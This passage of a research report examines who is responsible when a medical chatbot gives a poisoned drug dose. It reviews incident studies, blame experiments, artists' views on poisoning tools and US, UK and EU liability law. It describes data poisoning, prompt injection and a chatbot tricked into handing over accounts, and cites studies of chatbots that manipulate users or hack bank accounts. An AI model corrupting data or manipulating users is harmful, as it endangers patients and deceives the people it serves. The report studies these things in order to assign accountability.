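Richards and colleagues conclude that knowing who is responsible does not make a response more likely. The first row of the table is weak evidence for this, with 16 incidents where about 22 would be expected, a gap that could be chance. The second row is stronger evidence, with about 14 incidents where four or five would be expected. But those responses came from victims, parents and legislators, because there was nobody else to respond. In one case, state politicians drafted new laws in response to fake nude pictures of pupils circulating at a New Jersey high school. An unidentified poisoner might likewise provoke legislation without anyone having to answer to the victim.

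In the clinic case, the developer and the deployer are separate, and the findings for such cases are discouraging. Richards and colleagues found no response from any large technology company when another business had built a product on its language model and the product did harm. Such companies did respond when they had released the chatbot themselves, as with Tay and Google's Gemini. Some organisations that used or supplied AI blamed each other. After a program for predicting sepsis in hospitals made far more errors than advertised, its developer said that customers had been able to adapt it to their own practice. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running AI-written articles under invented names, said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. If the patient complained, the developer could say that the clinic chose how to use the model, and the clinic could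 say that the developer had vouched for it.

Victims with more power may also get better answers. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay insulted members of the public, but it opened a formal inquiry within a month when one of its AI systems harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it rests on very few cases. If the pattern holds more widely, the developer could give a fuller explanation to the clinic, as a paying customer, than to the patient.

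### Coding who held each position

In a larger study published in November 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues examined whether companies had warned their investors about the kinds of harm their AI later caused. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. They kept the 1,901 involving a company that had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the incident.

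Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, coded every incident from its records and linked news articles, and had to support each label with a quotation. It agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. For each incident it identified the deployer, the provider (the organisation that put the system on the market under its own name) and the upstream provider (the organisation that supplied the part that failed or through which the harm came). Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed before or afterwards. Companies that only provided the system had warned in advance of 58 percent of incidents, compared with 24 percent for companies that only deployed it. Companies themselves reported 33 incidents (1.7 percent).

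The coding has no position for a poisoner. It can record that an outsider misused a system, but not who the outsider was. The designers had some reason to leave this out, since they were studying companies' disclosures. The AI Incident Database handles attackers no better. When hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into giving them access to Instagram accounts in April 2026, the database listed them as deployers alongside Meta. If applied to the clinic case, the new study's coding would probably list the clinic as both provider and deployer, because it built the chatbot and offered it to patients. The developer of the underlying model would be an upstream provider, which the main analysis leaves out, and the person who wrote the false dose would not appear.

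Neither study shows how many incidents involved poisoned data. Allmendinger and colleagues grouped poisoning with jailbreaks, hidden instructions and model theft, and Richards and colleagues sorted incidents by who was involved rather than by technical cause. So there is no reliable count, even of the cases that reached the news.

### Poisoning that never becomes a case

An incident enters these databases only if someone notices harm, connects it to an AI system, and gets it into the press. Richards and colleagues add that the collection relies almost entirely on reports in English and that a few volunteers submit many of them. For a poisoning to be recorded as one, someone must also discover that the error was deliberate. If the patient's overdose reached the news without that discovery, the database would include the injury, but Allmendinger and colleagues' rules would class it as false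 information that nobody intended.

Known cases overrepresent stunts, because people who pull stunts want publicity, whereas someone who plants a false dose for money or revenge wants to stay hidden. Suppose that in one year there are five stunts and 50 secret poisonings, and only one of the secret ones is discovered. The record would show five stunts and one serious case, and readers would conclude that most poisoners are pranksters when ten out of eleven were not. These numbers are invented, and the real number of secret poisonings could be close to zero. The lack of reported injuries is consistent with many secret poisonings or almost none.

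Companies also decide much of what becomes public. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024, but the public heard about it in October, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media. Chen, in the South China Morning Post, describes the company's statement about "maliciously interfering" with a training task as a reply to those rumours. Without the rumours, the case might never have come out. A developer that finds poisoned pages in its training corpus can usually delete them and say nothing. It may have sensible reasons, such as not teaching others what works, but patients who had already relied on the model would never find out.

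### Who gets identified and where the answers stop

Poisoners are usually identified because they come forward, as Germain did, or because they work inside the organisation they are accused of harming, which knows who had access. Outsiders, such as Tay's abusers or the Reddit group, are mostly not identified individually, and neither are people who pay others to plant poisoned data. This leaves the same accountability gap that the clinic's patient faces.

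The company whose name is on the chatbot is nearly always identified, so it receives the complaints. It typically apologizes, promises to improve or changes its policy, and nothing further happens. Upstream suppliers are rarely named. Allmendinger and colleagues found only 53 more incidents when they included these suppliers, perhaps because journalists seldom ask who supplied the model or the data. None of the five cases led to a public inquiry into a training corpus.

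The only known demand for compensation in the five cases was ByteDance's, against its own intern. The company had a named defendant, its own technical records and the money to sue, none of which the patient would have at the start.

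## Studies of whom people blame and how artists see poisoning

When a model hurts someone, people form opinions about who was at fault, even if nobody is held responsible, and some of those people serve on juries. Psychologists study these opinions by giving people a short invented story about a harm and asking them to rate or divide the blame. No experiment of this kind seems to involve someone corrupting a model's training data, and few involve hackers. RAND's *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* describes a hypothetical lone hacker who disables a car and demands a ransom, but it covers who might be liable in a civil case, not whom the public would blame. The nearest experiments involve a criminal who misuses an AI system, or a harm that arises through training data.

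### A malicious user and a careless developer

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, recruited British and American adults online and gave them an invented report about an AI system that had hacked hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated separately how much each party was to blame, from 0 to 100.

In the fourth of their five experiments, 81 people read that a malicious user told an AI system to "generate money quickly by infiltrating accounts at Zonda National Bank". In this story, the developer had learned in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Another 78 people read that the user only asked the system to make money quickly and then went shopping. In this version, the system hacked the bank without being told to, and the developer had not tested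 it properly.

| Average blame (0 to 100) | Malicious user | User with a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| User | 87.5 | 36.4 |
| Developer | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AI system | 49.2 | 68.5 |

People blamed the malicious user most, but the developer was only ten points behind, a fairly small difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The difference between the user and the AI system was more than one standard deviation. If people reacted to the clinic case in the same way, they would blame the poisoner most and a careless developer nearly as much.

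Adding a careless developer to the story did not reduce the malicious user's blame, which was about 87 both in this experiment and in an earlier one without a developer. The blame of the user with the harmless request fell from 50 to 36 when the developer was added, even though the new version also said that this user had left the system unsupervised. People may therefore think, much as Kiener does, that other people's faults cannot reduce a deliberate wrongdoer's blame.

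Participants blamed the developer about equally in both versions, so the presence of a criminal did not seem to excuse it. But the developer's conduct also differed, since it knew of the danger in one version and had failed to look for it in the other. A better test for poisoning would keep the developer's conduct the same and tell some participants that a stranger had planted the false dose and others that a pharmacist had misprinted it. Investigators in the story had also traced the hacking to a named user, whereas most poisoners are never found.

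### A criminal who is never found

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American adults with university degrees to act as jurors on stories that included a criminal who escapes. They trained the participants to look for a lack of reasonable care, a harm that would probably not have happened otherwise, and a harm people could have foreseen. Each participant read two of four stories and divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI system, and the system itself.

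In one story, a fan makes fake recordings of an influencer crying that kidnappers have taken her, and shares them on a forum. An anonymous scammer plays one to her husband, who pays $100,000. The police never find the scammer and can't tell whether the company's AI tool or ordinary software made that recording. Participants could not give the scammer a share. Even after the researchers also removed the AI system from the list, 44 of the 52 people in one group gave the company nothing. They apparently wanted evidence that its product had played a part, although the scammer was never found. The clinic's patient would have the same difficulty if nobody could show where the false dose came from.

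Another story concerns training data. An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, the company trains on it by default, and the chatbot later reproduces long excerpts for strangers. The author loses a $100,000 book deal. On average, participants divided the blame much as the researchers had built into the story, with 45 percent each for the company and the editor and 10 percent for the author. The model had memorized accurate text that nobody had tampered with, so the result is weak evidence of how people would judge a poisoner.

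Overall, 36 percent of participants gave the AI system some fault in at least one story. These people were not much more likely than others to think that AI systems have minds. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. Three people had given identical answers about the novel: 10 percent to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the chatbot. Their second answers differed:

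| | Author | Company | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Participant A moved the chatbot's whole share to the company, and participant B divided it among the other parties in proportion to their shares. Participant C took blame away from the company and gave more to the author. If a court reduced the author's compensation by his share of the fault, he would lose $25,000 of the $100,000 under C's second answer, compared with $10,000 under the first.

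In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, some of the system's share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the company. In 26 answers, the victim or the user received more blame than a proportional division would have given them.

In the story closest to medical advice, a man with a kidney condition ignores a chatbot's warning to see a doctor, also fasts on a friend's advice, and ends up in hospital. Participants gave him 64 percent of the fault on average, although the researchers had written the story to suggest 50. Jurors might react similarly to a patient who took a false dose from a chatbot that had displayed a standard line about consulting a doctor. They would have less reason to, because the man knew about his condition, while the patient had no way of knowing that the dose was false.

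### The machine and the nearest person

Earlier experiments mostly concerned cars. In two studies, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however hard the situation was to handle. But Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human driver when the two shared a car and both made mistakes. Carro and Lagnado also found less blame for the machine when they swapped the roles in their bank story. A human who decided to hack the bank after a vague request from an AI system received 94 points of blame, while an AI system that made the same decision received 74.

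People may also blame the machine for manipulation that the company designed. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes a study of chatbots that manipulate their users. When a chatbot hid its reasoning, 13 participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. Some participants suspected that companies use warnings about AI errors to deflect blame. That suspicion is reasonable and applies equally to the developer of a poisoned model.

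People often blame whoever was nearest to the harm, even if that person had little control. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which 250 people read about a car whose automation failed unexpectedly. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that participants, asked how responsible each actor was, held drivers responsible for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments with 2,668 people, who held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for a pedestrian's injury than they held passengers in an ordinary taxi, though neither had any control over the vehicle.

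Surveys in medicine show a similar pattern. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* reports a survey in which 39.5 percent of answers held the surgeon responsible, even when the robot made most or all of the decisions. Another 25.1 percent held the manufacturer responsible, and 21.3 percent the hospital. A nurse who passed on a poisoned chatbot's answer could be blamed in a similar way.

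Ignorance may partly protect such people from blame. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) found that when drivers or soldiers did not know about the programming that led to a harm, people shifted blame from them to others. People would likewise blame a clinic less if it did not know its chatbot was poisoned, and would probably blame the developer more.

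### Three reasons for blaming an AI system

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that the public's habit of blaming machines is useful information. Their article, published in April in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, is an opinion piece with no new data. They agree that an AI system can't be responsible, and that treating it as responsible lets companies avoid responsibility. But they think complaints about a system show where the people and institutions around it have failed, and they sort the complaints into three kinds.

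In complaints based on ignorance, people blame the system because they don't understand how it reached its answer. Killoran and Park infer that the system's designers should have made it more transparent. The clinic's patient might well make this complaint, but the developer of a poisoned model may not understand the answer either. A clearer explanation of how chatbots work would not have exposed the false dose.

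People complain of diminished control when they feel that a system overruled them or left them no way to intervene. This complaint would fit a nurse whose manager had told staff to trust the chatbot, or a patient who could not reach a pharmacist. Killoran and Park recommend restoring human oversight, which would also help with a poisoned model if a pharmacist checked the doses.

Condemnation is the judgment that something unacceptable happened, as when people say a system "put lives at risk". In the clinic case, this complaint could be about the poisoner's lie or the missing dose check, and an angry patient may not know about the lie. Killoran and Park connect public blame to designers, deployers, institutions, users and regulators, but not to an outsider who wanted the system to fail. An investigator using their scheme would probably find the careless companies and miss the poisoner.

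Poisoners can also distort this information. Activists who want people to give up on chatbots are trying to provoke condemnation, so a rise in complaints might be due more to their campaign than to a developer's carelessness.

### What artists say about poisoning

For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States for about an hour each. They recruited through Reddit and Twitter and invited both supporters and opponents of generative AI, but mostly critics responded. The artists' work included fan fiction, drawing, games and crochet, and only one artist lived mainly off their art. Most objected that companies had trained AI on artists' work without asking.

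Only one of the 15 talked about poisoning tools. This artist, who makes visual art, fan fiction and music, liked the idea that corrupted datasets would make image generators produce something unexpected. The others mostly described refusal. Several avoided generative AI out of solidarity with other artists, and one had stopped putting art online and shared it only in person. Another had seen fan fiction writers ask at the top of their stories that no one scrape them, but doubted that this would stop anyone. The paper also cites fan fiction writers who deliberately wrote sexually explicit stories to spoil the training data.

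None of the artists quoted in the paper discusses how a poisoned model might affect its other users. But one worried that even a model trained with permission could make pictures that demean people, so some of these artists would probably take seriously the objection that poisoning could harm bystanders.

*Somesite I Used To Crawl*, a 2024 survey of about 200 artists, suggests that protective tools are much more popular than these interviews imply. In a group of 169 of them, 71 percent used Glaze, so at least about six in ten of the whole sample did. Some mentioned Nightshade or watermarks. These figures show that many artists will alter their pictures to protect their style, but not how many would damage a model that other people use.

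The survey also asked artists about tools that would block AI crawlers. Those who wanted such tools most often said they wanted to protect their work, had not consented to its collection, or had not been paid. The few who were neutral or reluctant doubted that the tools would work or could be trusted. The reasons for wanting the tools are good reasons to refuse to take part in training, and the lack of payment might also be a reason to bargain, but none of them is a reason to make models fail in general.

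Many artists also expect refusal to fail. The survey asked about robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers what not to copy from a website. Of the artists who had never heard of it, 77 percent doubted that AI companies would respect it. The researchers found that only one major AI data crawler ignored it, so the artists may have been too pessimistic, although the file does not affect pictures that companies have already copied. An artist who wrongly believes that refusal is useless may turn to poisoning too soon.

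*At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) reports that some artists see data poisoning as the only way to protect their work, though not a permanent one. But it counts large watermarks and Glaze as poisoning, as well as Nightshade. A survey that used the term this broadly would overstate support for corrupting models. Most Reddit posts about cloaking and poisoning only discuss the tools.

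Artists' views can also change quickly. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed Chinese painters who resisted generative AI in 2021 and 2022, adopted it for practical reasons over the next two years, and began to reconsider in 2025. Taylor and colleagues interviewed their 15 artists in spring 2024, so some may think differently now. A painter who poisoned pictures and later took up an image generator could be among the users who get bad results from the poisoning.

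### Where public opinion and philosophy part

Studies like these can establish what people will accept as fair, but not what is fair. In the jury experiment, after participants learned that an AI system can't bear fault, the victim's share rose in 13 of 95 answers by more than a proportional division would explain. The facts of each case had not changed, so those participants may have raised the victim's share because they needed someone to blame.

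The public also disagrees with most philosophers about control. Under the usual conditions for blame, passengers in driverless cars are not to blame for a crash, and neither is a patient who trusted a clinic's chatbot. Many people still blame those who rely on a machine. Even philosophers who treat such reactions as evidence of who is responsible can consider a common reaction unfitting.

Hart and Honoré expected people to trace blame no further than the deliberate wrongdoer, but Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the developer almost as much as the malicious user. This finding may conflict with Hart and Honoré's view less than it seems to, because the developer knew of the danger and arguably had a duty to guard against it, which is the exception they allowed.

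The widest disagreement may come when nobody is at fault, as with the pharmacist's honest misprint. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* warns that people's desire to blame someone can go beyond what they themselves believe is morally right. Jurors who felt that desire, and could not blame the chatbot, might decide that the patient should have checked the dose.

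## What the law says about liability for poisoned models

Courts have almost no experience of data poisoning. As of December 2026, no prosecution for poisoning a model's training data appears to have been made public, and the nearest civil case, ByteDance's suit against its former intern, concerns tampered code. Lawyers must therefore rely on laws written for hacking, broken contracts and faulty goods. Under those laws, the clinic's patient has a better claim against the developer and the clinic than against the poisoner.

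### Whether poisoning is a computer crime

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, contains two offences that might apply. The first is getting information from a computer without permission, or by exceeding the permission one has. The second is knowingly transmitting a program, information, code or command and so intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data, a program or a system, which sounds much like what poisoning does to a model.

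Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, applied both offences to a user who feeds bad data to a service that keeps learning from its users, as Microsoft's Tay did. They concluded that this user has probably committed the damage offence. The access offence was less certain, because American appeal courts disagreed about whether breaking a service's rules counts as exceeding one's permission. The Supreme Court largely settled this in 2021, when it ruled on a police officer who had searched a police database in return for money. It held that someone with permission to look something up does not commit the offence by doing so for a bad reason, as Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted.

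The person who posted the false drug dose, however, published a page that a crawler copied, and sent nothing to the developer. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that publishing the page caused a transmission, and that the poisoner meant to damage the model. Owning the page isn't a complete defence, since someone who puts a virus on their own website can be guilty of damaging visitors' computers. HubSpot's *Poisoning your enemies is generally frowned upon* predicts that a developer would compare Nightshade to a virus, and notes that there is no direct precedent. The comparison is weak for an artist who alters her own pictures, because a virus acts without the visitor choosing anything, while a cloaked picture does nothing until a developer decides to train on it. It is stronger for pages written only for crawlers to collect.

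Intent may decide such cases. A prosecutor could quote Poison Fountain's stated wish to damage AI systems, which Landymore reported, but would have no such evidence against an illustrator who only wants companies to leave her work alone. It is less clear whether the clinic's poisoner meant to change a model. They did if they wanted chatbots to repeat the false dose, but not if they only wanted to mislead people who read the page.

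Sending something to another person's system carries more legal risk than changing one's own page. An article in Lawfare, a law and security publication, argues that prompt injection is illegal for the same reason as SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a website's form to get at its database. Siva Kumar and colleagues think that breaking into the server that holds a dataset would be illegal access on any reading of the law.

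British law is broader in one respect, since the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers recklessness as well as intent. A person who knowingly does something unauthorised to a computer can be guilty if they were reckless about impairing a program or the reliability of data, so a protester who foresaw the damage without wanting it might be guilty. An artist changing her own pictures, however, could sincerely deny knowing that the act was unauthorised.

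In 2006 the High Court in London considered the case of a teenager who had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The defence argued that anyone who runs a mail server agrees to receive email. The court held that this agreement does not cover messages meant to disrupt the server. A prosecutor could likewise argue that a developer agrees to collect ordinary pages, but not pages designed to corrupt its model. The poisoner could answer that the teenager sent the emails, whereas the developer collected the page itself, perhaps after the page's owner had asked it not to.

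Tanner and colleagues defend poisoning in an article that SoylentNews reposted. They say only that criminal penalties may apply under American or British law, and they call the position of individual poisoners "less clear" than that of companies. Their caution seems right until a court decides a case.

### Contracts and lawsuits against the poisoner

Companies can also rely on contracts. Terms of service often forbid users to interfere with a service, and Tanner and colleagues think poisoning would probably break them. But terms bind only the people who have agreed to them. An artist who has never opened an account with the developer hasn't agreed to its terms, and a person who posts false doses on a forum has agreed to the forum's terms, not the developer's. Siva Kumar and colleagues doubt such terms stop determined attackers, and worry that the terms mainly frighten off honest security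 researchers.

A developer that sued an artist for cloaking her pictures would have to explain how it got them, and she might countersue for copyright infringement. It would also have to show how her few pictures, among hundreds of millions, had affected the model. These difficulties may explain why there seem to be no such suits.

The patient can sue the poisoner too. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows private lawsuits over a short list of harms, including physical injury and interference with medical care, but the patient would face the same questions about transmission and intent as a prosecutor. Fraud or negligence law might also support a claim. American courts sometimes let a claimant sue an unnamed person and then order a website to hand over its account records. That helps only if the host kept records, and the patient would still have to prove that those pages caused the overdose,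 which would be very difficult.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most claims over what their users post, even if the site has ignored a complaint. In the EU, a host can lose its protection if it knows about illegal content and leaves it up, though a false statement about a drug isn't always illegal.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates companies rather than the people who poison data. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or guides medical treatment. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to track where their training data came from and check it for gaps and biases. The data must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

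Article 15(5) requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks that manipulate the training data, and it names data poisoning explicitly. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these measures should suit the system's risks and context. A careful provider whose defences fail has therefore not necessarily broken the law, which is sensible because nobody can certify that a model is free of poison. This flexibility also leaves a lot for standards bodies to decide. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines how hard the requirements will be to put into practice in light of machine-learning research, and aims to help those bodies turn them into tests.

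In the clinic case, the clinic is the provider because it built the chatbot and offers it to patients, even though it has never seen the training corpus. The developer supplies a general-purpose model and has different duties. It must document the model for businesses that build on it and, if the model is among the most powerful, protect it adequately against attack. The clinic's best way to comply with Article 15(5) is probably to test the chatbot and check the doses it gives.

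The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring. For systems already covered by EU product-safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. A chatbot that advises on doses would probably be in the second group, as a medical device. Regulators enforce the Act mainly with fines, which do not compensate an injured patient.

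### The EU's new product liability rules

Compensation comes from a different law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985. According to William Fry's *The future of product liability under revised EU directive*, member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market from that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but software that its maker substantially changes on or after that date counts as a new product.

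Liability under the Directive is strict, so the patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not carelessness. Because the Directive expressly counts software as a product, the patient could claim against the clinic as the maker of the chatbot and against the developer as the maker of a component. A clinic that had bought a finished chatbot would normally be liable as a manufacturer only if it had put its own name on the product. A compiler that gives its corpus away is probably not liable under the Directive, which exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity and says in its preamble that information is not a product.

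Developers may try to rely on that last rule. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a false drug dose from a chatbot is also just information. But the chatbot is software that produces advice, whereas the newspaper only printed someone's advice. The patient probably has the better argument, though no court has ruled on the question under the new Directive.

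A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. According to the preamble (Council of the EU, 2024), a security weakness can make a product defective, and a manufacturer cannot make a dangerous product safe just by adding warnings. So a standard line telling patients to consult a doctor would not protect the clinic.

The rules on proof may help the patient most. Once a patient has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, including documents the developer has to compile. If the developer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove. The Council of the EU text gives machine learning as an example of what can cause such difficulty, and the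 patient doesn't have to explain how the system works. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A developer that kept no copy of its training data can't disclose it, but that may not matter much. The defect is that the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, and the clinic's record of the conversation shows this. The patient does not have to prove who poisoned the model, or even that anyone did.

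Courts will also presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Because the AI Act's duties have been postponed, a patient probably can't use a breach of Article 15(5) to trigger this presumption until 2028. A breach of existing medical device rules may trigger it instead.

Under European Union law, the poisoner's act does not reduce the developer's or the clinic's liability. The manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause an injury, and the preamble gives the example of an attacker who exploits a security weakness. Liability can be reduced only if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was at fault.

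The developer's best defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The developer can argue this because no method finds all poisoned data. But the patient can reply that the defect was the wrong dose, which a comparison with a drug reference would have revealed. Member states may also remove this defence for certain products.

The Directive covers death, personal injury, and damage to private property and data, so someone who asks an image generator for a car and gets a cow has no claim under it. The Directive does cover free chatbots supplied by a business. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 excludes free services, so it may not help people harmed by a free AI application, according to *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026).

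The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims that depend on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and connect a company's fault with what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. A patient who wants to sue a clinic for carelessly choosing another company's chatbot therefore still depends on national law.

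The UK has no single set of penalties for AI and leaves them to each sector's regulators, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*. The law firm warns that businesses with poor checks on their data risk negligence claims. It advises them to have suppliers guarantee the integrity of their data and to agree in advance who pays for any harm. Such a contract would help the clinic recover money from the developer, but it could not take away the patient's own claim.

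### Claims in the United States

American patients would rely mostly on state law. In a negligence claim, the patient must show that the developer or the clinic owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused the injury. The poisoner's wrongdoing does not automatically excuse either of them, because courts generally hold a careless party liable if the wrongdoing was a danger it should have guarded against, such as theft from a bank that left its vault open. It is harder for the patient to prove which precaution the developer should have taken, because the developer has most of the evidence.

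Product liability can let a claimant win without proving carelessness, but American courts have hesitated to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected the claims of two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. The court said that product liability did not extend to the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check them.

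Claims about design have recently done better. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intimate attachment to a chatbot. In 2025 the judge let the product liability claims go ahead and said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Google remained a defendant because the mother alleged that it had contributed the underlying technology knowing the risks. That may help a patient who wants to sue the developer as well as the clinic. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case.

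*K.G.M. v. Meta*, a case about social media rather than chatbots, did reach a jury. The judge held that Section 230 protects decisions about what to publish but not about design. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google liable for building addictive platforms that had harmed a young woman's mental health, and awarded $6 million. Kumar and colleagues note that the companies planned to appeal.

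These rulings apply only partly to a poisoned model. In both cases the claimants challenged features that the companies had chosen, such as endless recommendations or a chatbot that acts like a lover. Developers don't choose to have a model give a false dose, so the clinic's patient would have to argue that the missing dose check was itself a design fault.

### Hilbert's layers of intent

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 30 October, Hilbert (2026) argues that rulings like these share a principle. Hilbert maintains that every part of an AI system carries somebody's intention, so there is always someone who can be held liable.

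Hilbert divides an AI system into five layers. Investors and developers decide what the model should optimise. The developer chooses the training data and methods. The deployer decides who will use the system and with what safeguards. The user writes a prompt. After release, operators and users have a continuing duty to watch for harm and act on it. At each layer, a court can ask whether the choice belonged to the party, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and how large the party's share of the liability should be.

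This does not require anyone at the developer to have chosen the chatbot's words. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. Someone who makes a die that can land only one way intends that result, while the maker of a fair die intends only the range of possible results but can still be at fault if some of them were foreseeably dangerous. The more specifically a person intended an output, the more blame they deserve for it.

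Hilbert's five layers do not include an outsider who corrupts the data. If a court applied the principle anyway, the poisoner would be liable first, as the only person who intended that particular false dose. The developer chose to train on web text but did not intend the falsehood, so its liability would depend on whether it should have foreseen this kind of harm. Negligence law already uses that test, so considering the developer's intentions adds little. The same test applies to a driver who chooses to speed but does not intend to crash.

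Hilbert also makes the case law look more settled than it is. The argument relies on four cases, none of which involved sabotage, and only *K.G.M.* has produced a verdict. In *Garcia*, *Anderson v. TikTok* (about videos that an algorithm recommended) and *Mobley v. Workday* (about software that screens job applicants), judges decided only that the claims could go ahead.

Hilbert admits that existing law leaves four gaps. The table applies them to the clinic case.

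| Gap | Problem for the patient | Hilbert's proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Many suppliers | Nobody can say how much the compiler, the developer and the clinic each contributed | Make each contributor prove how much of the harm was its own, or pay victims from a shared fund |
| Opaque models | The patient can't prove what the developer should have done differently | Presume a defect if the harm was of a foreseeable kind, and let the company rebut this |
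| Changes after release | The clinic may have removed the model's safeguards | Spell out each party's duty to monitor, and move liability towards whoever made the change |
| Slow courts | The chatbot keeps answering patients while lawyers argue | Create a public agency with expert staff and the power to act before harm occurs |

The first repair has precedents in the law on toxic waste, vaccines and nuclear power. Under American toxic waste law, a single contributor may have to pay for the whole cleanup unless it proves that the harm can be divided, in which case it pays only its share. A tax on every vaccine dose pays for vaccine injuries, and nuclear operators pool their insurance. About 60 percent of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury, according to Hilbert. A similar fund for medical chatbots could pay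 a patient harmed by a false dose without deciding whether the error came from a poisoner or a misprint.

The presumption of defect would change American law much more than European law, since the new Directive already contains a version of it. The Directive also lets member states use compensation schemes for victims when nobody can be held liable or the liable company has gone bankrupt, but does not require them to create any.

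### An objection from unpredictability

In July 2026, before Hilbert's article appeared, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) questioned in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* whether the law can rely on foresight. They were writing about regulation more than compensation. Regulators hold people responsible for risks they can predict and control. But an AI agent chooses its own means of reaching a goal, and its suppliers may keep what they know about its weaknesses to themselves, so the business that uses it may neither know about the risks nor be able to control them. Treating the AI as an employee or a machine doesn't solve this, because legal responsibility for employees and machines also depends on what was foreseeable. Reed and colleagues think this basis for responsibility may become "increasingly unworkable".

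If Reed and colleagues are right, Hilbert's chain of intentions could be complete and still not help a victim, because everyone in it might have been unable to foresee the harm. This is a serious objection for an agent that orders and dispenses drugs by itself. It is weaker for the clinic's chatbot, because they accept that autonomy doesn't alter responsibility when an AI system only presents information and a human makes the decision, and because poisoned medical text was a published risk before the developer trained its model. They would also leave the main responsibility with businesses that use AI and give suppliers duties that match what those suppliers know and control.

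Both sides have interests that could affect their views. Hilbert has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, and Microsoft paid for part of the research by Reed and colleagues.

### What the patient would recover

The rule for dividing damages can matter more to the patient than the rule for establishing liability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the injury costs the patient $1,000,000 and a court assigns 60 percent of the responsibility to an unknown poisoner, 30 percent to the developer and 10 percent to the clinic. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full amount from any one of them, and whoever pays can ask the others to contribute. In the table, the developer and the clinic are assumed to divide the missing poisoner's share in proportion to their own, three to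 one.

| Invented figures | Each pays only its share | Any one can be made to pay all |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoner (never found) | $0 | $0 |
| Developer | $300,000 | $750,000 |
| Clinic | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| **Patient receives** | **$400,000** | **$1,000,000** |
| **Patient's uncovered loss** | **$600,000** | **$0** |

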